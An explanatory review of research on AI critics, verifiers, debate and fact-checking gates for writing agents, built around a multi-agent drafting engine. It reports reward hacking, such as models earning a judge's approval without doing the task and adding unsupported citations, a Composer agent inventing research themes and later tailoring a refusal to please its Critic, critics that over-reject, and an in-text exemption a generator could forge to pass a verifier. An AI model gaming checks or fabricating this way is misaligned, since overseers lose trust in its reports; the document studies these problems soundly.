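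4. Further training pushed the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Because the contractors knew which bugs had been inserted, they could check whether a critique had found them instead of relying on how persuasive it sounded. CriticGPT was not rewarded simply for reporting more bugs, since the ratings also penalised invented bugs and trivial complaints. But most of its training examples contained a bug, which may have biased it towards reporting one.

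CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the humans did. In general, models that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug.

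The researchers could control this trade-off. They generated several candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models. They found that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer false ones. These people often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered its output.

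Newer models have not removed the trade-off. In the code-review tests of *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found at least 23 per cent of the known issues, but no more than 8 per cent of its comments matched a known issue. With Opus 4.8, it found 13 per cent of the issues, and 16 per cent of its comments did.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The verifier described any faults and gave the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward for the score was

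1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If an expert had given a proof 0, the verifier could earn full reward by also giving it 0, even if it described a fault that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a wholly invented justification now earned 0.

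The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The improvement partly reflects training to satisfy the meta-verifier. Still, Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch, which suggests that a second check should examine the reported faults rather than repeat the whole review. In a writing system, another model could receive the flagged claim, the objection and the source passage, and decide only whether the objection holds.

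Some developers reward critics when their feedback leads to a better revision. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding a critic only for another model's revised answer did not make the critic better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *RefCritic* (2025) instead rewards both correct verdicts and successful revisions. A critic used as a gate must give correct verdicts, because a draft with no errors should pass without revision. A critic can otherwise learn to reject too readily, and the training of the small SEVA verifier did tend to favour rejection.

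### Debate when the judge cannot read the text

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) imitated that gap in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by letting only the debaters read a science-fiction story. The debaters argued for three rounds over two possible answers to a question about the story. They could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation matched the text.

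| What the judge received | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Also one model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Also two models arguing for opposing answers | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story, with no debate | 92.5% | Not tested |

An opponent helps because a lone advocate can leave out whatever damages its case. Suppose one model argues that Sunday opening brought the invented library 6,000 extra visits, and quotes the two annual totals. If the annual report also mentions that a neighbouring library closed that year, an opponent has an incentive to quote that passage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier study, people judging a lone advocate made many of their errors because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. When Khan and colleagues made their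 models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when there was only one advocate.

But in the last row of the table, which matters most for a fact-checking agent, the model judge did better with the story than with two models arguing about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same pattern on a wider set of reading tasks. Judges were more accurate with a debate than when they answered without the article, but not more accurate than when they had the article itself. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where no information was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage.

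Much of the problem that debate solves therefore comes from hiding the text from the judge. A verifier with source access can read a passage and its surroundings, while a judge of a debate depends on what the debaters choose to quote. The stories were short enough to read whole, at a median of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Debate might compare better with direct reading when the sources are far too long for one context window or too technical for the judge, because a debater could then point to the page that matters.

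### Debate when nothing is hidden

A verifier that can open the sources might still gain from an opponent that points out what it has overlooked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

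The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is better than severe instructions usually achieve, because misses fell without a comparable rise in false alarms.

The successful pairings met two conditions: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as evidence rather than check them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the resulting advice takes little compute to follow, since nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement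 and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges more than model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent accuracy, whereas hearing only one side did not help them. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The people had more room to improve because they started with much lower accuracy.

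Adding more judges did not help the models. When panels of similar models discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

A judge may also find a debate harder to follow than a joint effort to resolve the disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

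Debate may be more useful in training than in checking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate did less reward hacking, or earning a judge's approval without doing the task properly. This training would improve the generator before it writes a draft, but the result doesn't show that debating each finished draft is worthwhile.

### Searching for evidence against a claim

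A verifier can also be adversarial by searching for documents that would refute the claim. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) tested how much it matters whether a search looks for support or refutation. Their system has Llama 3.1 8B write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then retrieves real documents that resemble the article. For each of 500 claims, they asked for one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one that was neutral.

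The framing changed which documents the system found. When the researchers pooled the documents from any two framings, 44 to 58 per cent appeared under only one. If the two lists were equally long, 28 to 41 per cent of each list was missing from the other. But the share of claims given each verdict stayed within 4 percentage points of the system's usual results.

Individual verdicts can change even when the totals stay stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For one claim, about a politician and a hospice company, the supporting search led to "conflicting evidence", the refuting and neutral searches led to "refuted", and the usual search led to "not enough evidence". The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided search did little to shift the system's verdicts overall, but it doesn't show how many wrong verdicts a refuting search would correct.

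The model also refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, such as the claim that 5G causes Covid-19, but refused to write at least one refuting article for only 2. A system that searches for evidence for and against a claim may therefore have a weaker search on one side without its developer noticing.

Finding contrary documents is only useful if the verifier then reads them fairly, which the search agents with planted hypotheses sometimes failed to do.

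A search for refutation also cannot replace a search for support. A verifier that only tried to refute claims about the invented library would accept the one about staff spending, and probably the invented survey too, because the annual report contradicts neither. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a researcher's account of using AI agents in economic theory, makes a similar point about mathematical claims. It treats an adversarial verifier's objections as leads to investigate, and warns that failing to refute a claim does not certify it. This is another reason to search for refutation only after finding support for a claim.

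### Opposing teams in CARP

CARP checks claims against Wikipedia by combining debate with retrieval. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a remedy for confirmation bias in single agents. One team of models looks for reasons to accept a claim, and another looks for reasons to reject it. Each team reviews the other's statements and may change its position before a moderator gives the verdict.

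The paper cites earlier work to support its claim that single agents have confirmation bias. It does not measure whether a single agent searches for evidence selectively or reads it unfairly, so its experiments cannot show that opposing teams reduce this bias. The full system does score higher than a version in which the models decide without opposing teams, by 2.18, 1.45 and 2.66 points on claims that required two, three and four Wikipedia articles, and by 3.15 points on another collection.

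These differences are modest and come from single runs, with no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. The paper concludes that the benefit grows as claims become more complex, but it was smallest on the claims that required three articles. Removing the teams also removes a lot of computation, since the full system makes roughly 34 to 58 model calls per claim. A fairer test would let neutral models draft, review and revise with the same number of calls.

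The teams also receive the same retrieved documents, so their opposition can affect how they interpret the evidence but not what the search found. If the documents are insufficient, the models may draw on their memory, which would be a serious flaw in a verifier that has to establish what a draft's sources support. CARP's component for clarifying each part of a claim mattered more than the opposing teams did. Removing it lowered performance by 2.67 to 5.20 points.

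### Assigned and sincere opposition

Opposing teams argue for positions the developer assigned them, much like a devil's advocate in a meeting. An old objection to this practice is that people discount criticism from someone who has been told to criticise. Experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in others than devil's advocates did. Because the experiments studied how people think about a problem rather than how accurately they check facts, the result is at most suggestive for a verifier.

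A language model critic that is free to agree is the practical equivalent of a sincere one. If it objects to 80 per cent of wrong claims and 10 per cent of right ones, an objection is eight times as likely when the claim is wrong, so the objection is evidence even before anyone reads the reasons. A critic ordered to oppose everything objects to every claim, so the judge can learn only from its reasons, and a capable model can produce plausible reasons against a true claim.

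In one version of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a model chose which answer to defend, and an opponent had to argue for the other. Compared with hearing the first model alone, judges were much better at rejecting its answer when it was wrong, but slightly worse at accepting it when it was right.

Most claims in a good draft are right, so the small loss of accuracy on right claims applies more often than the large gain on wrong ones. Suppose that an assigned opponent makes the judge 20 percentage points more accurate on wrong claims and 3 points less accurate on right ones. The judge then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 3 ÷ (20 + 3), or about 13 per cent, of the claims are wrong. A developer might accept the extra false alarms anyway, since a published fabrication usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

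The critic that Elasky and colleagues used was free to agree, which may be why it reduced wrong approvals without making judges reject many more correct answers. They did not test the same critic with instructions to oppose, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

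## Why check facts before quality?

The Perseverance Composition Engine reviews a draft's quality only after the Corroborator has found support for every claim, so good writing can't make up for an unsupported claim. Experiments give good reasons to prevent this. A draft that must pass both checks has to meet the same standard in either order, so the order mainly affects how much work the checking takes and what feedback guides each revision.

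### The procedure

As Waites describes it, the engine works like this:

1. The Composer writes a draft from the sources and the task specification.
2. The Corroborator compares the draft's claims with the sources and returns SUBSTANTIATED or FABRICATED.
3. If the verdict is FABRICATED, the Composer receives the reasons, revises the draft and sends it back to step 2.
4. If the verdict is SUBSTANTIATED, the Critic gives the draft a quality score from 0 to 100.
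5. If the score is below 85, the Composer receives the Critic's comments, revises the draft and sends it back to step 2.
6. If the score is 85 or more, the engine accepts the draft.

The score is the Critic's estimate of how likely a reputable peer-reviewed journal is to accept the draft. Waites chose 85 as a practical compromise, high enough to stop seriously deficient drafts but low enough to reach in a reasonable number of revisions. Under its instructions, the Corroborator must reject a draft that is only "mostly verified" and must judge whether the sources support the draft, regardless of how well it is written.

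Step 5 leads back to step 2 because any revision can introduce an unsupported claim. Suppose a draft about the invented library says only that visits rose by 15 per cent in the year Sunday opening began. The Critic might reasonably ask why they rose. The annual report doesn't give a reason, but the Composer could satisfy the Critic by writing that Sunday opening brought in 6,000 extra visits. The Critic can't tell that this goes beyond the evidence. Even deleting a word such as "probably" can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

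The text is checked again after every revision, so the engine accepts only text that the Corroborator has passed. Checking facts last would therefore give no extra protection against late errors. Anyone who copy-edits the accepted draft should send it through the factual check again.

### A gate or a weighted average

A system could instead combine facts and quality in a single score. Suppose it has two drafts about the library. One is well written, but its main finding comes from the survey that never took place. The other is dull but accurate.

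| | Polished draft | Plain draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 95 | 70 |
| Supported claims | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Factual score | 90 | 100 |
| Average, with equal weights | 92.5 | 85 |
| Result at the gate | Rejected | Goes on to quality review |

The polished draft gets the higher average unless facts carry more than 71 per cent of the weight. If each draft had 50 claims and the polished one still had a single fabrication, facts would need more than 93 per cent, because the fabrication would take only 2 points off the factual score. The average can therefore mask a false central claim more easily in a longer draft.

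The gate stops the polished draft only if the verifier catches the invented survey. If the verifier misses it, the draft goes to the Critic and scores very well. The gate also treats a draft with one wrong date the same as a draft that is invented throughout.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs a numerical reward and making highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers often calculate that reward as a weighted average. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a reward that weights a content checklist at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and search use at 0.1. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a report with worthless citations can still score 0.8, although the checklist may penalise some of the same faults.

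*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training a model to raise its average score across criteria can make its answers worse. The researchers trained small models to answer medical questions, with a reward that added up points for meeting separate criteria. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on similar criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on other criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters.

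The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes affected the reward. Naming one more item, without analysing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, and gave each group a condition that would void it. The model's score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, higher than with the simple sum but still well below the untrained model's. On writing tasks, however, two model judges almost always preferred the answers of the model trained with the simple sum to those of the untrained model. The simple sum seems most harmful where one point decides whether an answer is useful, as a report's central claim often does.

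### Does good prose buy leniency?

Facts may also need a separate check because a reviewer who likes a draft could go easy on its claims. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In one set of 500 pairs, another model had added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. In other sets, the wrong answers either sounded certain while the right ones sounded hesitant, or had professional formatting. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

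| Judge | Invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning | Confident tone | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Gemma 4 did no better than chance when wrong answers included invented citations. Yin and colleagues report no results for unaltered answers, so the table doesn't show exactly how many mistakes the citations caused. But the pairs with invented citations and the pairs with a confident tone came from the same question set, so difficulty is unlikely to explain Claude's 20-point gap between them. Invented citations helped wrong answers much more than a confident tone or a tidy layout did.

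The warning came before the judgement and told the model that such cues could mislead it. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes. Asking Claude to review its verdict afterwards corrected only 28. In this review, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still found no bias in its choice.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on a much larger set of prompts. Adding a citation, whether real or invented, increased hallucination (false or unfounded output). The increase was greatest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. References can therefore disturb a model's handling of true claims as well as make false ones more convincing. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

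A quality score is a poor substitute for a factual check, even if the reviewer is not biased. In a Polish legal examination described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), human examiners thought highly of the models' style and language, but no model wrote a legally sound judgment. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) between an answer's relevance to the question and its correctness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wu and Aji, in which models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the writing.

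None of this shows that the factual check has to come first. The judges in the experiment with invented citations had no sources, whereas a verifier with access to them would look for the cited study and fail to find it. If the verifier works in a fresh context and doesn't see the quality score, a good review can't influence it. But the order does affect the revisions. A Critic that reviews an unchecked draft may praise the invented survey or ask for more detail about it, which gives the Composer a reason to keep it.

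### Which order costs less?

Checking facts first can save work, since there is little point in polishing a paragraph that the verifier will later reject. Whether it saves money depends on what each check costs and how many drafts it rejects. If a system stops as soon as a draft fails, the average cost of one round is

facts first = cost of factual check + share of drafts that pass it × cost of quality review

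quality first = cost of quality review + share of drafts that pass it × cost of factual check

Suppose that half of all drafts fail on facts and a fifth fail on quality.

| Draft | Factual check | Quality review | Facts first | Quality first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with few sources | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.18 |
| 50 claims that each need a search | $10.50 | $0.10 | $10.55 | $8.50 |

The $10.50 comes from DeepFact-Eval's cheaper rate of $0.21 per claim, and the other prices are invented. For the long draft, reviewing quality first is cheaper because a $0.10 review sometimes makes the $10.50 fact-check unnecessary. In general, the check that costs less per rejected draft should go first.

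The calculation leaves out the cost of polishing text that later fails on facts. If polishing a draft costs $0.20, a fifth of drafts need it, and half of those then fail the fact check, the waste averages at most two cents per draft. That is far less than the two dollars that the quality review saves on the long draft. Cost probably mattered little in the Perseverance Composition Engine either way, since a completed project cost $0.29 on average.

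A quick screen could go first instead of a full quality review. It would reject drafts that are unfinished or don't address the request, and the detailed review would wait until after the factual check. The Composer would then spend little effort polishing unchecked text, and the verifier would not have to read drafts that fail the screen.

### FACTS Grounding

Each task in FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that it must answer from the document alone. An answer counts as accurate only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support.

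*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) screened out inadequate answers because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, but the answer is useless. The screen rejected an answer only if all three judge models found it inadequate. It lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent, enough to swap the top two models.

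*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, FACTS Grounding v2, which keeps the same 1,719 prompts but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with revised instructions. Each judge passes or fails the whole answer, and a model's score is the average of its two pass rates. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, at 74.2 per cent. Jacovi and colleagues put the screen before the check for support, while Cheng and colleagues describe the check for support first, but the order doesn't affect the score because an answer has to pass both.

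Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 320 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 17 per cent of the answers that the document supported, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 27 per cent. The published figures also imply that Gemini accepted about 51 per cent of the answers that contained an unsupported claim, and GPT-5 about 32 per cent. Such errors matter less in a leaderboard, which compares average scores over many answers, than in a writing system, where the judge decides whether a single draft passes.

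### A reviewer that cannot see the sources

Waites keeps the sources from the Critic so that it judges only what the draft establishes. Suppose a draft recommends that the library keep opening on Sundays because visits rose by 15 per cent. The figure is right, but a reader will ask whether the extra visits were on Sundays. A reviewer who has seen a table of visits by weekday in the annual report might fill in the missing step without noticing that the draft never makes it. The Critic hasn't seen the table, so it has to ask for the step.

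There is some reason to check facts before quality, because the Critic has to assume that every factual claim is true. Its comments are more useful once another agent has checked those claims. The Critic could not check them from memory, since *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that even leading models struggled to assess the factuality of long answers.

A drawback is that the Critic may ask for something the sources don't contain, such as the cost of staffing the library on Sundays. If the Composer invents a figure, the Corroborator will reject it, and if the Composer leaves it out, the Critic may keep the score below 85. The system needs to let the Composer write that the sources don't give the cost, and the Critic's instructions should tell it to accept this.

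Waites argues for the source-blind Critic but does not test it. The paper leaves comparisons with other designs to future work, including a single agent that does everything and separate agents that are told to respect the boundaries but not forced to. Even those comparisons would not isolate the effect of withholding the sources. To measure that effect, someone would need to have the same Critic score the same drafts with and without the sources.

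Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar test when they designed their screen. Three models judged whether 450 answers adequately addressed the user's request, once with the source document and once without it. Without the document, all three agreed better with human labels on a measure that gives adequate and inadequate answers equal weight, but their plain accuracy was about the same or slightly lower.

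The error rates suggest why. They appear to be calculated with an inadequate answer as the thing to detect, which would fit how few answers the screen rejected. If so, the judges missed 63 to 81 per cent of the inadequate answers without the document, and 74 to 92 per cent with it. They also wrongly rejected fewer adequate answers when they had the document, so it made them more lenient in general. This supports Waites's argument, but the models date from 2024, and a long document may simply have distracted them.

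### Rewards that depend on the facts

Some developers build a factual gate into training, so that a model gets no reward for a good answer unless its claims are supported. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, used such a gate to train a small model that searches the medical literature, answers a question and explains the answer with citations. When they rewarded the model mainly for correct answers, accuracy rose by 5 percentage points, but the share of claims whose citation was missing or didn't support them rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

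Chen and colleagues then withheld the reward for a correct answer unless every claim had adequate support from its own citation. They set a minimum for each claim because a high average could hide a fabrication. The share of faulty claims fell to 4.7 per cent, and accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent. The final reward also gave credit for relevant searches and stronger support, so this requirement may not explain the whole fall. The requirement also applied to a reward for correct answers rather than for good prose.

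Other gates test different things. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scores each stage of a forecasting agent's work for quality if the stage passes a validity check, and gives it −1 if it contains a fatal error such as a fabricated fact. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write weather reports, rewards quality only if the model has retrieved a minimum amount of data. This shows that the model retrieved the data, but not that the report agrees with it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 or 0 for factual correctness and has no separate reward for quality. Its verifier looks for contradictions with retrieved documents, so it might pass a claim that no document mentions.

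*Baichuan-M3* (2026) does nearly the reverse. Its penalty for factual errors depends on how well the answer already performs the medical task, so the pressure to be accurate grows as the model becomes more capable. The developers worried that a simple penalty would encourage reward hacking.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence against a strict factual reward. The researchers trained two small models with different rewards, then measured how many answers contained no unsupported sentences and how much of the important information the answers covered.

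| Reward | Qwen3 4B: fully supported answers | Qwen3 4B: coverage | Llama 8B: fully supported answers | Llama 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.6% | 0.364 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 51.2% | 0.163 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 14.9% | 0.528 |
| Half support, half coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 49.9% | 0.457 |

Models rewarded only for support learned to say less. When the reward averaged support and coverage, the Llama model had far better coverage and nearly as many fully supported answers, but Qwen lost most of its gain in support. Wang and colleagues also report that a gated reward, which counted coverage only if the whole answer was supported, did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task, though their main results omit that version.

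A model in training learns from a single number, so if nearly all its ambitious answers score zero, the easiest way to improve is to be cautious. A Composer also receives the reasons for a rejection, so it can fix just the claim that failed. If it cuts too much, the Critic should reject what remains.

A factual check can encourage padding too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward dominated by factuality rose as an answer included more true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length. A draft full of them would pass the Corroborator, so a system that checks facts first still needs a quality reviewer to remove them.

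### When the gate rejects a sound draft

The main objection to a strict gate is that false alarms add up over a long draft. With a false-alarm rate of f and independent errors, a draft with n supported claims and no others passes with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
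| 8% | 43% | 1.5% | Almost never |

The bottom row uses roughly the false-alarm rate estimated earlier for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. At that rate, a gate would reject nearly every sound draft of 50 claims. To pass 90 per cent of such drafts, the verifier could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 475.

Checking every revision makes the problem worse. If the Critic asks for two revisions, the draft has to pass three factual checks. With 50 supported claims and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would pass all three at the first attempt only 22 per cent of the time, if each check were independent. The system can avoid much of this by rechecking only the sentences whose wording or context has changed, along with any that depend on them, and keeping its earlier verdicts on the rest.

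In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A verifier that has trouble with specialised phrasing will flag several claims in one technical draft and none in a simpler one. This clustering lets more error-free drafts pass than the table suggests, but some will fail repeatedly. The Composer may then delete a true claim or make it too vague to dispute, like the answer about the company's revenue.

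One remedy is to grade errors by severity and let only serious ones block a draft. If 10 of the 50 claims are central, a sound draft passes 90 per cent of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 43 per cent of the time at 8 per cent. The verifier would still report minor errors for repair. Someone has to define "central" in advance, though, because models disagree about importance when they have no written criteria. The system must also not average results across claims, because many accurate minor claims could then offset a serious error.

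The Composer could also appeal against a flag by pointing to the passage that supports the claim. A verifier in a fresh context would then decide only whether that passage is enough. If appeals removed 80 per cent of false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would fall to 1.6 per cent, and a sound draft of 50 claims would pass 45 per cent of the time instead of 1.5 per cent. The appeal should give only the passage's location in the source, without an argument, because a fluent defence of a false claim could persuade the second verifier. Some real errors will still get through, because the Composer may point to a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim.

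Partial approval limits how much of the draft a false alarm can delay. Suppose the 50 claims are spread evenly over ten paragraphs. At a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, each sound paragraph has a 66 per cent chance of passing, so on average six or seven would go forward while the Composer worked on the others. This suits a reference work with separate entries better than an argument, because the Critic can't judge the whole argument while parts are missing, and an approved paragraph may rely on a claim in one that failed.

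If the same claim keeps failing, a person should decide. Waites resolved disputes between the agents, and the paper's appendix contains what looks like a human override. A passage about the engine's software states that the human author vouches for these details and that the Corroborator "need not object" to them. This is reasonable for facts that the author knows first-hand and the sources lack. But the exemption is in the text under review, where a generator could write one just as easily. It would be safer to record the decision outside the draft, where the Composer cannot edit it, with the name of the person who made it and the exact claim it covers.

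## What happens when drafts are revised until they pass?

A draft usually improves when its generator revises it using specific outside feedback, mostly in the first round. Later rounds can undo earlier gains, and each new attempt gives an unsupported claim another chance to get past the verifier. The Perseverance Composition Engine's record shows that its Composer kept revising until many drafts passed, but it doesn't show that the drafts became more accurate.

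### 474 projects

In January and February 2026 the engine worked through 474 projects. Waites gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects completed | 327 of 474 (69%) |
| Projects that failed | 86 |
| Projects that somebody abandoned | 60 |
| Documents the Corroborator rejected | 381 of 733 (52%) |
| Average number of iterations before acceptance | 4.3 |
| Average rise in the Critic's score, first to last | 24.9 points (98 projects) |
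| Average cost of a completed project | $0.29 |

Waites had no control group, so we can't tell from the table whether a single Claude model revising its own drafts would have done as well, or nearly as well. People also didn't check the Corroborator's verdicts against the sources, so the 381 rejections include an unknown number of false alarms and the 352 approvals an unknown number of misses. A rejection rate does not show how accurate a verifier is, although Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of real quality control.

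A project can be marked completed without a recorded approval from the Corroborator. Only 167 projects have any verdict from it on record, so at least 160 of the 327 completed projects have none. Some of these were presumably cataloguing jobs with nothing to check. Of the 167 projects, 47 had only approvals, 26 had only rejections and 94 had both. The totals don't show what happened between verdicts in the mixed group. Waites reads these as projects in which the Composer corrected its early fabrications, but the Composer could also have deleted the faulty claims or made them vaguer, or the Corroborator could have missed them at a later attempt.

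The rise in quality is measured by scores from the Critic, which is itself a language model. The engine stops revising when the score reaches 85, so a high final score is partly a result of the stopping rule. If the Critic's scores vary by chance, a project is also more likely to stop in a round when its score happens to be too high. The 79 per cent improvement given in the paper's abstract is the average of each project's percentage rise. A project that went from 28 to 92 would count as a rise of 229 per cent, so a few very poor first drafts can raise this average a lot.

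The cost is low by any measure, though $0.29 is the most favourable figure. All 474 projects cost $149.22, or $0.46 per completed project. Waites estimates a more realistic total of about $500 including planning and development, or about $1.50 per completed project. Neither total includes the supervisor's labour.

Waites supervised the agents continuously, setting the tasks and in one case accepting a text over the Critic's objections. This makes it harder to credit the agents with the improvement. The engine also analysed its own logs for the paper it drafted about itself. Much of the record seems to come from work on that paper, since Waites writes that composing it took about 500 projects.

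### An impossible task

In one project, the Composer's task was to summarise a body of research by identifying its main themes, key authors and conceptual frameworks, and it made five attempts. The only source was the raw transcript of a partly failed Google Scholar search, which contained titles, authors' names and snippets of text. Nobody could have written an honest summary from it.

| Iteration | What the Composer wrote | Corroborator's verdict | Critic's score |
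|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themes and frameworks it had invented | FABRICATED | None |
| 2 | A note that the source did not suit the task, with a request for clarification | FABRICATED | None |
| 3 | A bibliography of what the transcript contained | SUBSTANTIATED | 28 |
| 4 | An open refusal, with four alternatives for the user to choose from | SUBSTANTIATED | 85 |
| 5 | The refusal again, presented as a success for the institution, with ways to prevent such a mismatch | SUBSTANTIATED | 92 |

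In the fourth draft the Composer wrote, "I will not fabricate thematic synthesis." This was a much better outcome for the user than the first draft, which would have presented invented themes as a summary of real research. The gate was useful here because it stopped that first draft.

The later scores are harder to defend. The Critic gave the third draft 28, although that draft gave the user everything the transcript could support. The Critic's score is supposed to estimate how likely a reputable journal is to accept the text, but no journal would publish a refusal to summarise research, so the refusal's score of 92 can't mean that. If this project is among the 98 with before-and-after scores, it adds 64 points of "improvement" to the total, even though the Composer never produced the summary.

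The fifth draft also suggests that the Composer was writing for the Critic. After the Critic praised the fourth draft as "institutional design working correctly", the Composer presented its refusal as an institutional success and gained seven points, though the user already knew that the source was unsuitable and what the alternatives were.

### Had anyone told the engine to refuse?

The abstract describes the refusal as "neither instructed nor individually incentivised", but the appendix makes the first half of this hard to accept. A prompt shared by all the agents instructs them to acknowledge uncertainty rather than fabricate. The Composer's own prompt forbids fabrication and calls for text that the available documents fully support. The shared prompt also bars the agents that work on a draft from asking the user for clarification, which the Composer had tried in its second attempt. Since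 the Composer was not allowed to invent material or ask questions, and a plain bibliography had scored 28, it had almost no option left but to refuse. It may still have thought of the four alternatives without being told to.

The second half is doubtful too, because Waites writes elsewhere in the paper that the scoring "made honest refusal optimal". Perhaps "individually" means that no agent had a separate reward for refusing. The Composer still had to satisfy the Critic to finish the job.

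However, instructions alone were not enough. The Composer had the same prompt when it wrote the first draft, and it still invented the themes. The rejections probably pushed it to follow a rule it had ignored. That would make the gate useful, though it is less remarkable than honesty emerging from the structure of an organisation.

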